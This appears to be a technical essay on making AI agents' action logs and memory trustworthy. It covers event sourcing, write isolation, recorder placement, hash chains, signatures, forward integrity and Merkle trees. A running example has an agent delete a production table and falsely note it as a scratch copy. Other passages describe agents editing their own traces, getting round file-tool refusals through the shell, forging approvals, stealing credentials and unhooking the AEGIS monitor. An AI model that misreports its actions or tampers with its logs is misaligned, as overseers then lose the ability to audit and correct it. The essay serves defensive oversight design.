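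The version history can't replace the log. In the migration example, it would show when the agent wrote "scratch copy removed" and in which session, but contain nothing about the `customers` table. The log partly covers the notes, because it records each read or write of a memory file as a tool call. The customer has some control over both stores, since Anthropic keeps a session's history only until the customer deletes the session.

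Anthropic has also begun to use the log to repair the notes. *Dreams* describes an experimental feature in which a model reads a memory store alongside transcripts of past sessions and produces a reorganised store, merging duplicates and replacing outdated entries. The old store stays unchanged in case the developer prefers it. This process could catch the false note about the scratch copy, because the transcript contains the real command. But it is itself a form of consolidation, so it could also repeat the mistake or lose track of who said what.

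### Computing memory from one log

If the log is good enough to repair the notes, the agent might not need to store the notes separately, since it could rebuild them from the log. Software engineers call this event sourcing, and they used it in databases long before they applied it to agents. It has three parts.

The **log** is an ordered, append-only list of events. In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) gives each event an identifier, a type, its content, a timestamp, the name of whoever or whatever produced it, and a pointer to the event that caused it.

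The **projection** is the current state, which a program computes by going through the events in order. If *M*ₙ is the memory after event *n* and *e*ₙ is that event, then *M*ₙ = *f*(*M*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ), where *f* is a fixed rule for updating the memory and *M*₀ is empty. The only way to change *M* is to add an event.

**Replay** means running that computation again from the start. If *f* always gives the same output for the same input, replaying the whole log rebuilds the present memory, and stopping at an earlier event rebuilds the memory as it was then.

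Suppose that, in the migration example, *f* keeps the latest note on each subject. The next session starts work on the sign-up form, finds that the form cannot load any customers, and investigates.

| Entry | Event added to the log | Memory the agent is given afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 121 | Agent's note on migration 42: "Migration completed. Addresses now in their own table, scratch copy removed. Next: update the sign-up form." | The note in entry 121 |
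| 122 | Tool call: `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers`. Result: error, no such table | The note in entry 121 |
| 123 | Agent's note on migration 42: "Entry 120 deleted `customers` by mistake. Restore it before any other work." | The note in entry 123 |

The correction is a new event, and the old note stays where it was. Later sessions see only the corrected version, so they avoid the problems Zhou and colleagues found with stale memories. An investigator sees both, and can replay the log up to entry 122 to learn what was in the agent's memory when it began the wrong job.

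The projection can work without the agent's notes. A rule that listed every table removed by a successful `DROP TABLE` command would have added `customers` to the agent's memory right after entry 120, with no risk of a model misdescribing the command. This works only for facts that a program can extract by rule. Many useful notes, such as why an approach failed, still need a model to write them.

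Models complicate replay because the same prompt can produce different answers. Nakajima's system, ActiveGraph, saves every model and tool response in the log under a hash of the request. During replay, it looks up the saved response instead of making a new call. A demonstration that researches three companies for an investor produces 671 events, including the results of 103 model calls. It comes out byte for byte the same each time because it runs on recorded responses. Nakajima reports no evidence that agents work better this way. Replay also slows down as the log grows, and ActiveGraph cannot yet start from a saved midpoint.

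There is more practical experience with the model's working context than with lasting memory. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit for coding agents that saves all interactions as events and replays them to resume an interrupted conversation. Compaction is also saved as an event, and the original messages stay in the log. Saving an event takes less than a millisecond and recovering from a crash takes less than 20 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply.

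Amazon's L3M computes what the model sees in a similar way. Rewinding an agent adds a marker to the log, which hides the abandoned turns from the model but keeps them in storage (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026, *L3M*). L3M also gives each agent a set of text files, including one for lasting memories, and the agent may edit its own copy. In that respect it has two stores, although it computes the conversation from the log alone.

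A log can also be adequate for rebuilding memory but inadequate for an audit. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a software project in which four agents worked for about 15 hours and generated 86 events. These events recorded the start of the project, agents claiming and completing tasks, and tasks and phases moving forward. The simplified log left out individual file writes, on the grounds that a reader could infer them from the sequence. Such a log is enough to work out which tasks remain, but it would not show which command deleted a table. A team that wants one log for both purposes has to record what an auditor needs, even if rebuilding memory doesn't require it.

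The company would also have to keep old versions of the update rule, *f*, as evidence along with the log. If programmers change *f* in March, replaying January's events with the new rule may produce a memory the agent never had. Eisenach and colleagues mention a small case of this in L3M, which adds some notes to each prompt without logging them. Anyone who wants to reproduce a request exactly also needs those notes and the software version that formatted the request.

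### Whether a single log still needs write isolation

A breach does more damage when the log and memory share one store. An agent that altered the log would damage the evidence and also change what later sessions remember, and replay would reproduce the false history exactly. With separate stores, the same edit would leave the agent's notes unchanged.

OpenHands events are immutable only in the sense that the program does not change them after creating them. The toolkit saves them as ordinary files and by default runs the agent and its tools in a single process, so a shell command from the agent could have permission to rewrite the files. Running everything inside a container would protect the rest of the machine, but the agent could still reach the log unless the developer stored it somewhere else.

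Event sourcing's checks do not close this gap, because they only test whether the memory matches the log. ESAA stores a hash of the projected state and compares it with the result of a fresh replay. This would reveal a change to the projection, but not a change to the log if someone also updated the projection and its hash to match.

An agent in a single-log system still needs a way to save notes. ESAA and L3M both let it make requests that other software carries out. In ESAA, dos Santos Filho's design, the agent has no permission to write to the log or to the project's files. It submits a structured proposal, and an ordinary program checks the proposal against fixed rules, adds the event to the log and makes any change to the files. The two trial projects provide little evidence of how well the checking works, because neither produced a proposal that the program had to reject. In L3M, only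 the harness writes to the log, and the agent reaches it through tools.

The same arrangement would let the agent in the migration example save its note as entry 121, with the harness filling in the author's name. The agent could still write something false, but it could not record the note as an engineer's approval. If the projection also copied the author's name into memory, the agent would have a better chance in the next session of telling its own suggestions from the engineer's instructions.

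## Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

A harness that fills in the author of each entry protects the log only if the agent has no other way to change it. Many agents have a shell, a tool that runs any command on the computer. A shell command may be able to edit the log file directly, so write isolation has to prevent this.

### What write isolation requires

The restriction applies to every program run at the model's request, including scripts the agent has written, its subagents, and background processes that keep running after the session ends. A log has write isolation if none of these programs can change or remove an entry, and they can add one only by taking an action that the recorder (the program that writes the entries) records.

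The agent also must not have access to whatever controls the log. If it can edit the recorder's code or settings, it can change what later entries contain without opening the log file. If it can read the recorder's password or signing key, it can write entries in the recorder's name. If it can get administrator rights on the computer, perhaps because the engineer's account grants them without a password, ordinary file permissions will not protect the log.

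Append-only storage alone does not meet this definition. An agent with permission to append could not erase entry 120 in the migration example, but it could add a forged approval after it.

Write isolation and tamper evidence need different tests. To test write isolation, an engineer tries to write to the log with the agent's permissions and confirms that the write fails. To test tamper evidence, she alters a copy of the log and sees whether the check detects the change. A log that only an administrator can alter without detection passes the first test but fails the second.

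The logging library Arcaeon Ledger detects edits to its log but leaves the log within the agent's reach. It stores records as a hash chain in a single file, and if someone edits row 2 by hand, its checking program reports a mismatch at line 2. But it also gives the agent a tool for adding records, which pass the check whether or not they are true. An agent with a shell could also delete the whole file.

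### Older rules for shared computers

The problem is older than AI agents. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Defenders had mostly tried to keep outsiders away from the machine, but *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) considered a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run programs. An agent is in a similar position, since the company has given it an account, and an instruction hidden in a web page could make it act against the company without any break-in.

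The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. One way to write the list is as a matrix. For the migration example it might look like this:

| | Production database | Agent's memory | Recorder's code and settings | Action log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's commands | read, write | read, write | none | read |
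| Recorder | none | none | read | append |
| Engineer | read, write | read, write | read, write | read |

Write isolation depends on the last two cells of the agent's row and on the agent being unable to gain the permissions in the other rows.

Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for complete analysis and testing. If a program can change the mechanism, nobody can rely on its checks. If the system suspends the checks for certain programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard. Nobody can know that the mechanism works in every case unless they can test it fully. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system failed on size alone, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

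If a harness loads plug-ins that run with its own permissions, each plug-in can write to the log. The requirement that the mechanism protecting the log always be invoked therefore makes each plug-in part of that mechanism. A company that has reviewed the harness but not its plug-ins has not established write isolation.

A reference monitor decides whether an access may go ahead, but none of these requirements makes it keep a record. Clark and Wilson (1987) required one in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that businesses generally worry more about improper changes to their data than about secrecy. In their model, users cannot edit important data directly and have to run certified programs, such as one that posts a payment. The system controls which users may run each program on which data. Every certified program must also write enough information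 to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did. The log is protected data too, so users cannot edit it directly. Since the program that changes the data also writes the log entry, a user cannot make the change without recording it.

In the migration example, the component that sends SQL commands to the database would be the certified program. The comparison works less well for a shell, because a reviewer can establish what a payment program does but not what a tool that accepts any command will do. A harness can log the command and its output, but these may not be enough to reconstruct every effect, which could include a change to the log itself.

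### Five places for a recorder

The table lists five places where developers can put the recorder, starting with the easiest for an agent to subvert, and applies each to the deletion of the `customers` table.

| Where the recorder is | What it would capture of the deletion | What the agent would need in order to write to the log |
|---|---|---|
| A logging tool that the agent calls | Whatever the agent reports, perhaps "scratch copy removed" | Only the tool |
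| The harness, under the same user account as the agent's commands | `DROP TABLE customers` and its result | A shell command |
| A separate process between the agent and its tools | The same command and result, if the call passes through the process | Permission to write to the process's files, or its credentials |
| The operating system's kernel | A connection to the database server and the amount of data sent | Administrator rights, or a flaw in the kernel |
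| Another machine | Whatever passes through that machine or another component sends to it | A way into that machine, or a credential that lets it submit entries |

A recorder in the harness captures the exact command, while one in the kernel may be much harder to interfere with but miss the name of the deleted database table. The quality of the record therefore does not improve with every row of the table. Developers can avoid some of this trade-off by recording in one place and storing the entries in another.

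### A logging tool the agent can call

Arcaeon's documentation acknowledges a weakness in its logging tool. A log of the calls an agent chose to report is "still self-report", however good the cryptography, because the agent can always decline to call the tool.

The documentation illustrates this with a proxy, a program that relays messages between two others. With the proxy in front of the library's own logging server, the proxy's log recorded five calls and the server's log recorded none. Five calls are too few to estimate how often agents fail to report, but they show that a voluntary log can miss everything. Even an agent that called the logging tool after every step could log the same mistake that it wrote in its memory.

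### The harness under the same account

A recorder in the harness works without the agent's cooperation and captures each command as the agent issued it. But coding agents commonly run on a developer's computer under the developer's account, and operating systems grant file permissions largely by account. Unless the developer adds a barrier, a shell command from the agent has the same rights over the log file as the harness.

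In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed how much of an operating system's protection has carried over to agents. They took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in five widely used agent systems and in the research literature.

| Result | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Works in essentially the same way | 11 |
| Exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | 26 |
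| Exists, but works differently enough that the usual reasoning fails | 14 |
| No counterpart found | 65 |

In a conventional operating system, the kernel writes the audit log, and the program being audited cannot change it. Li and colleagues found that a coding agent's transcript, by contrast, is stored in files that the agent's own tools can modify. In tests, agents have altered their own traces.

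The counts are rough because most of the verdicts come from reading documentation and reasoning about the design, and "missing" means only that the researchers found no counterpart. They tested 25 of the mechanisms on three products, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The tests overturned two verdicts and refined seven others, so some of the untested ones are probably wrong too.

Making the agent's file-editing tool refuse to open the log would not be enough to protect it, because Li and colleagues found that a write refused by the file tool could still go through the shell. An instruction in the prompt to leave the log alone would be weaker still. Prompt rules meet none of Anderson's three requirements, because the model may ignore a rule, text from a web page can override it, and nobody can verify its effect in advance.

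The operating system can enforce the rule instead. If the agent's commands run under a second account with no permission to write to the log, the recorder can stay in the harness, where it captures the full command. The developer also has to protect the harness's program and settings from that account, including any settings file in the project folder. Setting this up requires some work but no new hardware or cryptography.

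### A separate process on the tool path

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a recorder that also acts as a firewall. A developer adds one line of code, which modifies the libraries the agent's program uses to communicate with the model. From then on, each tool call goes through four steps:

1. The modified library finds a tool call in the model's reply and holds it.
2. It sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway, a separate server program.
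3. The gateway searches the arguments for 22 patterns associated with attacks or leaks of private data, and applies the company's own policies.
4. The gateway allows the call, blocks it, or refers it to a person. In the last case the agent waits for up to five minutes.

AEGIS records every decision in a signed, hash-chained log. According to Nian and colleagues, each entry includes the tool's name, its full arguments and output, the time, and the policy decision. The entry also identifies the agent that made the call, but if another agent assigned the task, it doesn't record the whole chain of delegation.

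Speed is a poor reason to leave the recorder inside the agent's program. In 1,000 consecutive calls, AEGIS added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Yuan and colleagues put a model's usual response time at 1 to 30 seconds, so a user would not notice the delay. They tested a local installation, and a gateway in another data centre would take longer to answer. But the measured delay includes searching for attacks as well as communicating with the gateway, so a process that only recorded calls should be faster.

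AEGIS also blocked all 48 attacks in a collection the researchers had assembled, and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. Those results measure the firewall and do not show whether an agent could reach the log. The researchers' opening example is more relevant to that question, because an injected instruction makes the agent send a database command that reads the `users` table and then deletes the `audit_log` table. If a company keeps its log in the database the agent works on, the agent's ordinary password may be enough to delete the log.

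Yuan and colleagues treat the model as untrusted but trust the gateway and the modified library, so a company has to protect those two itself. The gateway's log is out of reach only if the agent's commands cannot write to the gateway's files or use its signing keys. The library is more exposed because it runs inside the agent's program. An agent that could edit that program might remove the line that loads AEGIS. Its later calls would then never reach the gateway, though the entries already in the gateway's log would survive.

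Arcaeon's proxy has a similar limitation. It sits between the agent and a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The documentation describes the proxy as a separate process that the agent does not own and cannot skip. But in the usual local set-up, the agent's program starts MCP servers itself, so the proxy would run under the same account as the agent's shell, and its log would be an ordinary file under that account. Running the proxy as a separate process does not protect the log unless that process also has different permissions.

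*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design much like ESAA's, in which agents only propose actions. A meta-agent checks the proposals, and only it can change the shared state or write to the log. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes spending $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either proposal fits the budget alone, but together they exceed it. The meta-agent can accept one and reject the other, and it logs exactly one entry for each decision, including the reason for any rejection.

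Sterling proves in a formal model of programming languages that the log will contain every decision. The proof assumes that the surrounding harness and sandbox work correctly. If one of the agents also had a shell on the machine that stored the log, it could act outside the proposal system, and the proof would not cover what happened to the log.

### The operating system's kernel

The kernel is the core of the operating system. A program has to make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. A recorder in the kernel can therefore capture what a script does after the agent has started it, which a recorder on the tool path cannot.

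*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes such a recorder for agents on supercomputers. (Its system is also called AEGIS but is a different one.) A small probe in the Linux kernel intercepts system calls, a collector assembles the evidence, and a central verifier keeps a tamper-evident log for the whole cluster. The system has about 4,300 lines of code, few enough for a determined reviewer to read. But it relies on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines, so it does not fully meet Anderson's size requirement.

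A record of system calls also omits much of what an action means. In the migration example, the agent would probably send its SQL command to the database over an encrypted connection. The kernel would handle only the encrypted data, so the record would not show whether the command had deleted `customers` or `customers_tmp`. This kind of recorder is better suited to files and programs on the agent's own machine than to remote services.

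*Governed MCP* (2026) moves the check on tool calls into the kernel instead, so the recorder receives the tool's arguments. Adding an entry to its hash chain takes 0.73 microseconds. The chain covers only the period since the computer last started. To continue it across restarts, the system would have to save a hash to disk at every decision. Each save would take about a millisecond, and the designers put this off because of the delay. That delay seems acceptable for an agent that spends seconds waiting for a model, since the log would remain verifiable after a restart.

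A kernel recorder is secure only while the agent lacks administrator rights. Developers sometimes grant those rights so an agent can install software, and an administrator on Linux can remove a probe or edit the files it produces.

### Another machine

Administrator rights on one computer don't automatically give an agent access to another. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a separate host decides whether each tool call may proceed and keeps the log. The software that runs the agent (the harness) holds neither the keys nor the policy. The service adds a row for every tool-call decision and every authentication attempt, successful or not. Anthropic's Managed Agents similarly keep the session log outside the harness and the sandbox.

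Keeping the log on another machine does not help if the agent can submit its own entries. The harness usually needs a credential to send records to a remote log, and developers often store credentials in environment variables, which programs started by the harness may inherit. An agent that found the credential could add a false approval from its own machine. An append-only credential would prevent the agent from removing entry 120, but the log would still lack write isolation. The harness therefore has to keep the credential away from the commands it runs, or a service such as the one in *aiAuthZ* has to write the entries instead.

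For the migration example, the best arrangement would be a recorder on the tool path that captures the exact SQL command and sends each entry to another machine. The agent could not reach the stored log with its database password or with administrator rights on its own computer. The people who run the other machine could still change the log.

### A log in the project folder

A log is harder to classify when application code writes it but it sits among the agent's files. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer and keeps two records. The agent writes the hash-chained lab notebook named in the paper's title, which contains its hypotheses, methods and decisions. This notebook is closer to memory than to an action log, although the software preserves old entries when the agent corrects them. The application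 writes the other record, a provenance log of what the agent did.

The provenance log, which the application writes, has much of what an action log needs. Brueckner and colleagues reason that a record the agent could write would not be evidence about the agent. For each tool call, the application adds a line with the tool's name, its inputs, the time, the model in use, and fingerprints of the files involved. If a script may have changed several files, the application compares the working folder before and after. It labels a connection between an action and a file "inferred" when the connection is uncertain, and "declared" when the only evidence is the model's own statement. In an earlier benchmark by the same company, overclaiming was the most common failure, at 31.4% of assessments.

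The application's code is meant to write the log, and Brueckner and colleagues gave the agent "no tool that writes to the provenance log". But the agent can run commands under the researcher's account, with the researcher's permissions, and the log is a plain-text file in the project folder. Unless the researcher has added some restriction, a command could rewrite it, so the log does not have write isolation. Brueckner and colleagues warn that the operating system will not stop the agent from reading the researcher's saved passwords, and the same reasoning applies to writing to the log.

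A clumsy edit to the log would probably leave a trace, because the application would log the command that made it as a tool call. But that entry might show only the name of a script, and a background process could alter the log after the entry appeared. A hash chain would not prevent this, because the process could rebuild the chain.

The log is still useful for its main purpose of catching a model that overstates its results. An agent that has honestly confused two data files has no reason to look for the log. The protection is much weaker against an instruction hidden in a downloaded document, a danger that Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge. The researcher also could not use the log to convince a sceptical reviewer that the agent had left it alone.

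For untrusted material, they recommend a container, a virtual machine or a separate user account. Running all the agent's commands under a separate account that can write only to the agent's working folder would protect the log, as long as the log was outside that folder. The researcher could still open the log as an ordinary text file. A container would help only if the log stayed outside it. If the researcher moved the whole application into the container, the log would be inside with the agent.

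## Making changes to a log detectable

Write isolation does not stop an administrator, an intruder or the company itself from editing the log. Cryptography can make such edits detectable later, as long as someone outside their control holds the right hash or key.

### A chain of five entries

Take entries 117 to 121 from the migration example, and let the log begin at 117 for simplicity. Each entry contains its number, its time, what happened, and the hash of the entry before it. If *e*ᵢ is the whole of entry *i* and *H* is the hash function, the stored hash is

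*p*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ₋₁)

Entry 117 has no predecessor, so it holds a row of zeros in place of the previous hash. Because *p*ᵢ is part of *e*ᵢ, each hash depends on all the entries before it.

Suppose the company wants to blame the agent's supplier for the lost table. Someone changes the time in entry 118 from 14:02:09 to 14:02:01, so the agent appears to have started work four seconds before the engineer approved it. A checking program later recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored one.

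| Check | Result after the change |
|---|---|
| Does entry 118 hold the hash of entry 117? | Yes |
| Does entry 119 hold the hash of entry 118? | No |
| Does entry 120 hold the hash of entry 119? | Yes |
| Does entry 121 hold the hash of entry 120? | Yes |

Only one check fails, because entries 119 and 120 are still as the recorder wrote them. In other designs, the same damage can cause more failures. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) defines the chain as *C*ᵢ = *H*(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ), where *X*ᵢ is the event and ‖ joins two pieces of text. A program that checks this chain by carrying its own recomputed value forward would find every value from 118 onwards wrong.

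Deleting entry 119 would also break the chain, because entry 120 would follow 118 but still hold the hash of 119. Swapping two entries would break it for the same reason. The checking program in *aiAuthZ* reports to an auditor whether the first fault it finds is a gap in the numbering, a wrong predecessor, or an entry that does not match its own hash.

A hash covers the exact bytes of an entry, which can cause false alarms. If two programs write the same event with its fields in a different order, the hashes will differ. The documentation for waxseal, an open-source logging library for agents, describes a live system whose programmers added fields to the hashed part of each entry without recording a version. Every old entry then failed the check. waxseal stores a fingerprint of the format in each entry, and if it does not recognise the format, it reports the entry as "unverifiable" rather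 than as tampered with. This matters because engineers who see too many false alarms may ignore real tampering.

### The newest entry and the rebuilt file

No entry follows entry 121, so no other entry holds its hash, and anyone who can edit the file can change entry 121 without breaking the chain. They could also delete entries 120 and 121, and the three remaining entries would pass every check. In the example, entry 120 was the newest for 18 seconds, until the agent saved its note. During that time, a forger could have changed `customers` to `customers_tmp` by editing only that entry.

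A forger who alters the log later has slightly more work to do. To hide a false time in entry 118, he has to replace the hash in entry 119. That changes entry 119, so he also has to replace the hash in entry 120, and then the one in entry 121. Entry 121 is the last in the file, so after these three replacements every check passes. In a longer log, a program could make the replacements.

The remedy for both problems is to keep a copy of the newest hash, called the head, where the forger cannot change it. If the company had sent the supplier the hash of entry 121 and the number of entries at 14:04, the supplier could later detect a changed final entry, a shortened log or a rebuilt chain. The supplier would not need to see the entries in the meantime, and the hash would take up only 32 bytes.

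The copy does not protect entries written after it was made. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) describes a chain for an agent's saved state, with a checkpoint that records the chain's hash and length after each cycle of the agent's work. An attacker can still cut off entries written since the last checkpoint, so the exposure lasts for one cycle. Arcaeon's documentation concludes that the longest gap between saved heads matters, not the average. If a company saved its head every minute but missed one night, someone could rewrite that night's entries.

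### Git history

Git, a version-control program commonly used for code, is a good test of these ideas because people often assume its history is permanent. Git stores a project as a series of commits, or saved changes. Each commit's ID is a hash that covers its contents and the previous commit's ID, so the history is a hash chain. A developer might well save each log entry as a commit.

But Git also comes with tools for rewriting the chain. The official Git book explains how to change, reorder, combine or remove commits so that developers can tidy their work before sharing it. *Lessons of History*, a chapter of a Git tutorial, compares this to airbrushing people out. An agent with write access to the repository could change the commit for entry 120, and Git would calculate new IDs for entries 120 and 121, leaving a valid history with no broken links.

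Only someone who already had an old ID could notice the change. Pragmatic Guide to Git's *Rewriting History by Rebasing* warns that rewriting commits causes problems for other developers who have the code, because their IDs no longer match. An auditor can use that mismatch to detect the change. If an engineer had downloaded the log at 14:05, her next update would show that the shared copy no longer included all of her commits. This would work only if the ID she held belonged to entry 120 or a later one, because entry 119 would have the same ID in both versions.

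waxseal's documentation suggests Git for a narrower purpose, which is to commit the head of a separate log and push it to a remote repository. This helps if the remote server refuses rewritten history, or if somebody else downloads the commit. If the agent's account can overwrite the remote copy and nobody has downloaded it, the commit offers no protection.

### Secret keys and signatures

Developers can stop a forger from rebuilding the chain by adding a message authentication code (MAC) to each entry. A MAC is a short value that a program computes from a text and a secret key. HMAC is a common way to make one from an ordinary hash function. An administrator who lacks the key can still damage the log but cannot calculate the MACs needed to make it look intact.

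*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of such a chain on logs of ten entries. The five attacks were changing a field, deleting the middle entry, swapping the first two entries, replacing a MAC with random characters, and forging the first entry while adjusting the second to match. Each was tried 100 times, and the checking program caught all 500 attempts. These results follow from the design, so the repetitions add little. The test did not cover removing entries from the end, which a chain of MACs does not reveal by itself, or an attacker who has the key.

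Anyone who can check a MAC can also make new ones, because both require the same key. If the company gave the supplier its key, either of them could have forged a disputed entry. A digital signature avoids this problem because the supplier needs only the public key to check it. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs above hash-chained ones for this reason.

The recorder can sign just the head, since the head depends on every earlier entry. Signing each entry separately would not reveal a deletion, because the remaining signatures would still be valid. Signing each entry is also slow. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when they moved the signing elsewhere, so signing took up about five-sixths of the time. This would not matter for an agent that issues a few commands a minute, but it might for a log server shared by thousands of agents.

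Write isolation keeps the agent's commands from reaching the signing key, but the recorder still needs the key to sign the log. If the key is on the recorder's machine, an intruder who takes over that machine can rewrite the log and sign the result. Moving the key to a separate signing service prevents the intruder from stealing it, but the intruder could still get a false history signed unless the service checks each request against a record of what it has already signed.

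A signature also doesn't protect against the signer. The company could remove entry 120, renumber the rest, and sign the new chain with its own key. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that a signature authenticates only the entries that somebody provides. The supplier needs an older signed head to expose the change. The two heads together would be strong evidence against the company, which could hardly deny its signatures without claiming that someone had stolen the key.

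### Keys that change after every entry

An intruder who steals a permanent key can forge old log entries as well as new ones. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and protects entries written before the intruder took over the machine. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee had defined the underlying property in 1997 and called it forward integrity.

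The method gives each entry its own key. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy of the starting key, *A*₁₁₇ in the example. An earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out what the recorder does for entry *j*, apart from the encryption it also applies:

1. It adds the entry to the hash chain.
2. It uses the current key, *A*ⱼ, to compute a MAC of the new chain value, and stores the MAC with the entry.
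3. It computes the next key, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ⱼ).
4. It erases *A*ⱼ.

Anyone can compute a hash function, but reversing one is infeasible. An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 121 finds *A*₁₂₂ there, but cannot forge entry 120 because he cannot calculate *A*₁₂₀ from what he has. The trusted machine can start from *A*₁₁₇, derive every later key, and check every MAC.

The intruder can still delete entries, which no cryptographic method can prevent. But if he removes entries 120 and 121, he cannot replace them or write a valid continuation after 119. waxseal also uses the key left on the machine to detect that the log was shortened, since a machine that has reached *A*₁₂₂ must have written entry 121.

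*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) expresses a similar requirement as a contest. The attacker receives the logger's current key and internal state, and wins by producing a different set of past entries that the checking program accepts. The logger is secure if the attacker has almost no chance of winning.

Entries written after the takeover have no such protection. If the agent gained control of the recorder at 14:02:50, just after entry 119, it would have *A*₁₂₀. It could then delete `customers`, record that it had deleted `customers_tmp`, and attach a valid MAC. Forward integrity would protect only entries 117 to 119. Those might still be useful because they could include the commands the agent used to gain control, but the log would be wrong about the most important action. Schneier and Kelsey regard this as a limit on any security measure, because a captured machine will write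 whatever the attacker wants.

The method also depends on the recorder erasing its old keys. According to waxseal's documentation, a Python program cannot reliably wipe a secret from memory. An automatic disk backup could also preserve a key. Whoever controls the trusted machine can use the starting key to forge the entire log. Forward integrity is therefore more useful to a company worried about intruders than to a supplier who distrusts the company.

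Schneier and Kelsey note that none of this is necessary if the recorder has a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine, because it can send each entry there immediately. Most agents are online whenever they work, so sending entries immediately is usually simpler. Changing keys are most useful for entries not yet sent, and for agents on laptops or in places with poor connections.

### Flaws in Linux's log sealing

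Even a sound scheme can fail if the checking program leaves out a step. Most Linux distributions install a logging program called journald, which has offered a version of forward integrity since 2012. It changes its key at fixed time intervals instead of after every entry. With 15-minute intervals, it would protect all five entries in the example with a single seal at 14:15 and then destroy the key. An intruder at 14:20 should be unable to alter the entries without detection, but one at 14:10 could alter them all.

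Dörre and Ottenhues found in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* that an intruder who broke in at 14:20 could alter earlier entries too. He could write a false entry dated 14:03 and seal it with the key for 14:15 to 14:30, because the checking program accepted old entries with a later interval's seal. The program also did not check for gaps between sealed intervals, so he could cut entries off the end of the log. A third flaw let him hide particular entries from an administrator who used filters to view the log.

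All three flaws had existed from the beginning. The developers accepted patches for the first two, and those patches appeared in version 255 of systemd, the package that includes journald. Yet NVD's *CVE-2023-31437 Detail*, an entry on the filter flaw in the US government's vulnerability database, records that the vendor reportedly denied any of the findings was a security vulnerability.

The hash functions and keys had worked as intended. The usual demonstration, in which a user changes one character and sees an error, would have passed on journald for more than ten years. A company that relies on a tamper-evident log should therefore test the checking program against altered copies of the log, including copies altered by someone who holds the current key.

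### Checking one entry among many

A hash chain is awkward when an auditor wants to check only one entry. Suppose the supplier holds the head of a log with a million entries and asks to see entry 120. To connect that entry to the head, the company has to provide data on every entry in between, which the supplier may not want to receive and the company may not want to disclose.

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until a single hash remains. This last hash, called the root, covers the whole log. For a log of eight entries, 117 to 124, the supplier can check entry 120 as follows:

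1. Compute the hash of entry 120.
2. Combine it with the hash of entry 119, which gives the hash for 119–120.
3. Combine that with the hash for 117–118, which gives the hash for 117–120.
4. Combine that with the hash for 121–124, which gives the root.

If the result matches the root that the supplier already holds, entry 120 is in the log exactly as shown. Besides the entry, the company had to provide only three hashes, called an inclusion proof, and did not reveal the contents of the other seven entries.

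Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a proof in a full tree of *N* entries needs log₂ *N* hashes. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains the construction, including for logs whose length is not a power of two, where a proof can need up to twice as many hashes. The table assumes 32-byte hashes and, for the chain, an entry halfway through the log.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in a Merkle proof | Size of Merkle proof | Size of hash-chain proof |
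|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes | about 128 bytes |
| 1,048,576 (2²⁰) | 20 | 640 bytes | about 17 megabytes |

The sizes exclude the entry itself and anything else a real system sends with it. On a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a complete proof of about 3 kilobytes, while a chain would have needed 800 megabytes.

The tree also lets an auditor check that a log has only grown. In the example, the root of the first four entries becomes the root of the left half of the eight-entry tree. A supplier who kept the earlier root can combine it with the hash for 121–124 and compare the result with the new root. If they match, nobody has changed the first four entries. Other lengths need more hashes, but never more than about three times log₂ *N*, or 60 for a million entries.

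Crosby and Wallach extended the tree so that an auditor can check search results. If the recorder marks every entry that deletes a table, each hash higher in the tree can also cover a marker showing whether any entry below it is a deletion. An auditor who asks for all the deletions can then confirm that the answer omits none of the marked entries, without searching the unmarked branches. This check depends on the recorder marking the entries correctly.

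These methods have long been used outside AI. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify secure websites, uses Merkle trees and now covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). That paper applies the same design to agents' actions. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and describes the signing methods in its own recorder for agent runs as established prior art. In an agent log, the software around the cryptography is more likely to be untested than the cryptography itself.

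### Two versions of one log

A dishonest company could fork the log by keeping two versions that are identical through entry 119. Entry 120 would record the deletion of `customers` in the insurer's version and of `customers_tmp` in the supplier's. Each version would have a valid chain, a valid Merkle tree and a genuine signature, so neither the insurer nor the supplier could find anything wrong by checking its own copy.

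Crosby and Wallach have the people who submit entries pass each signed root to auditors, who exchange and compare the roots and demand proof that later ones extend earlier ones. At least one auditor has to be honest. Publishing each root where everyone sees the same value would serve the same purpose.

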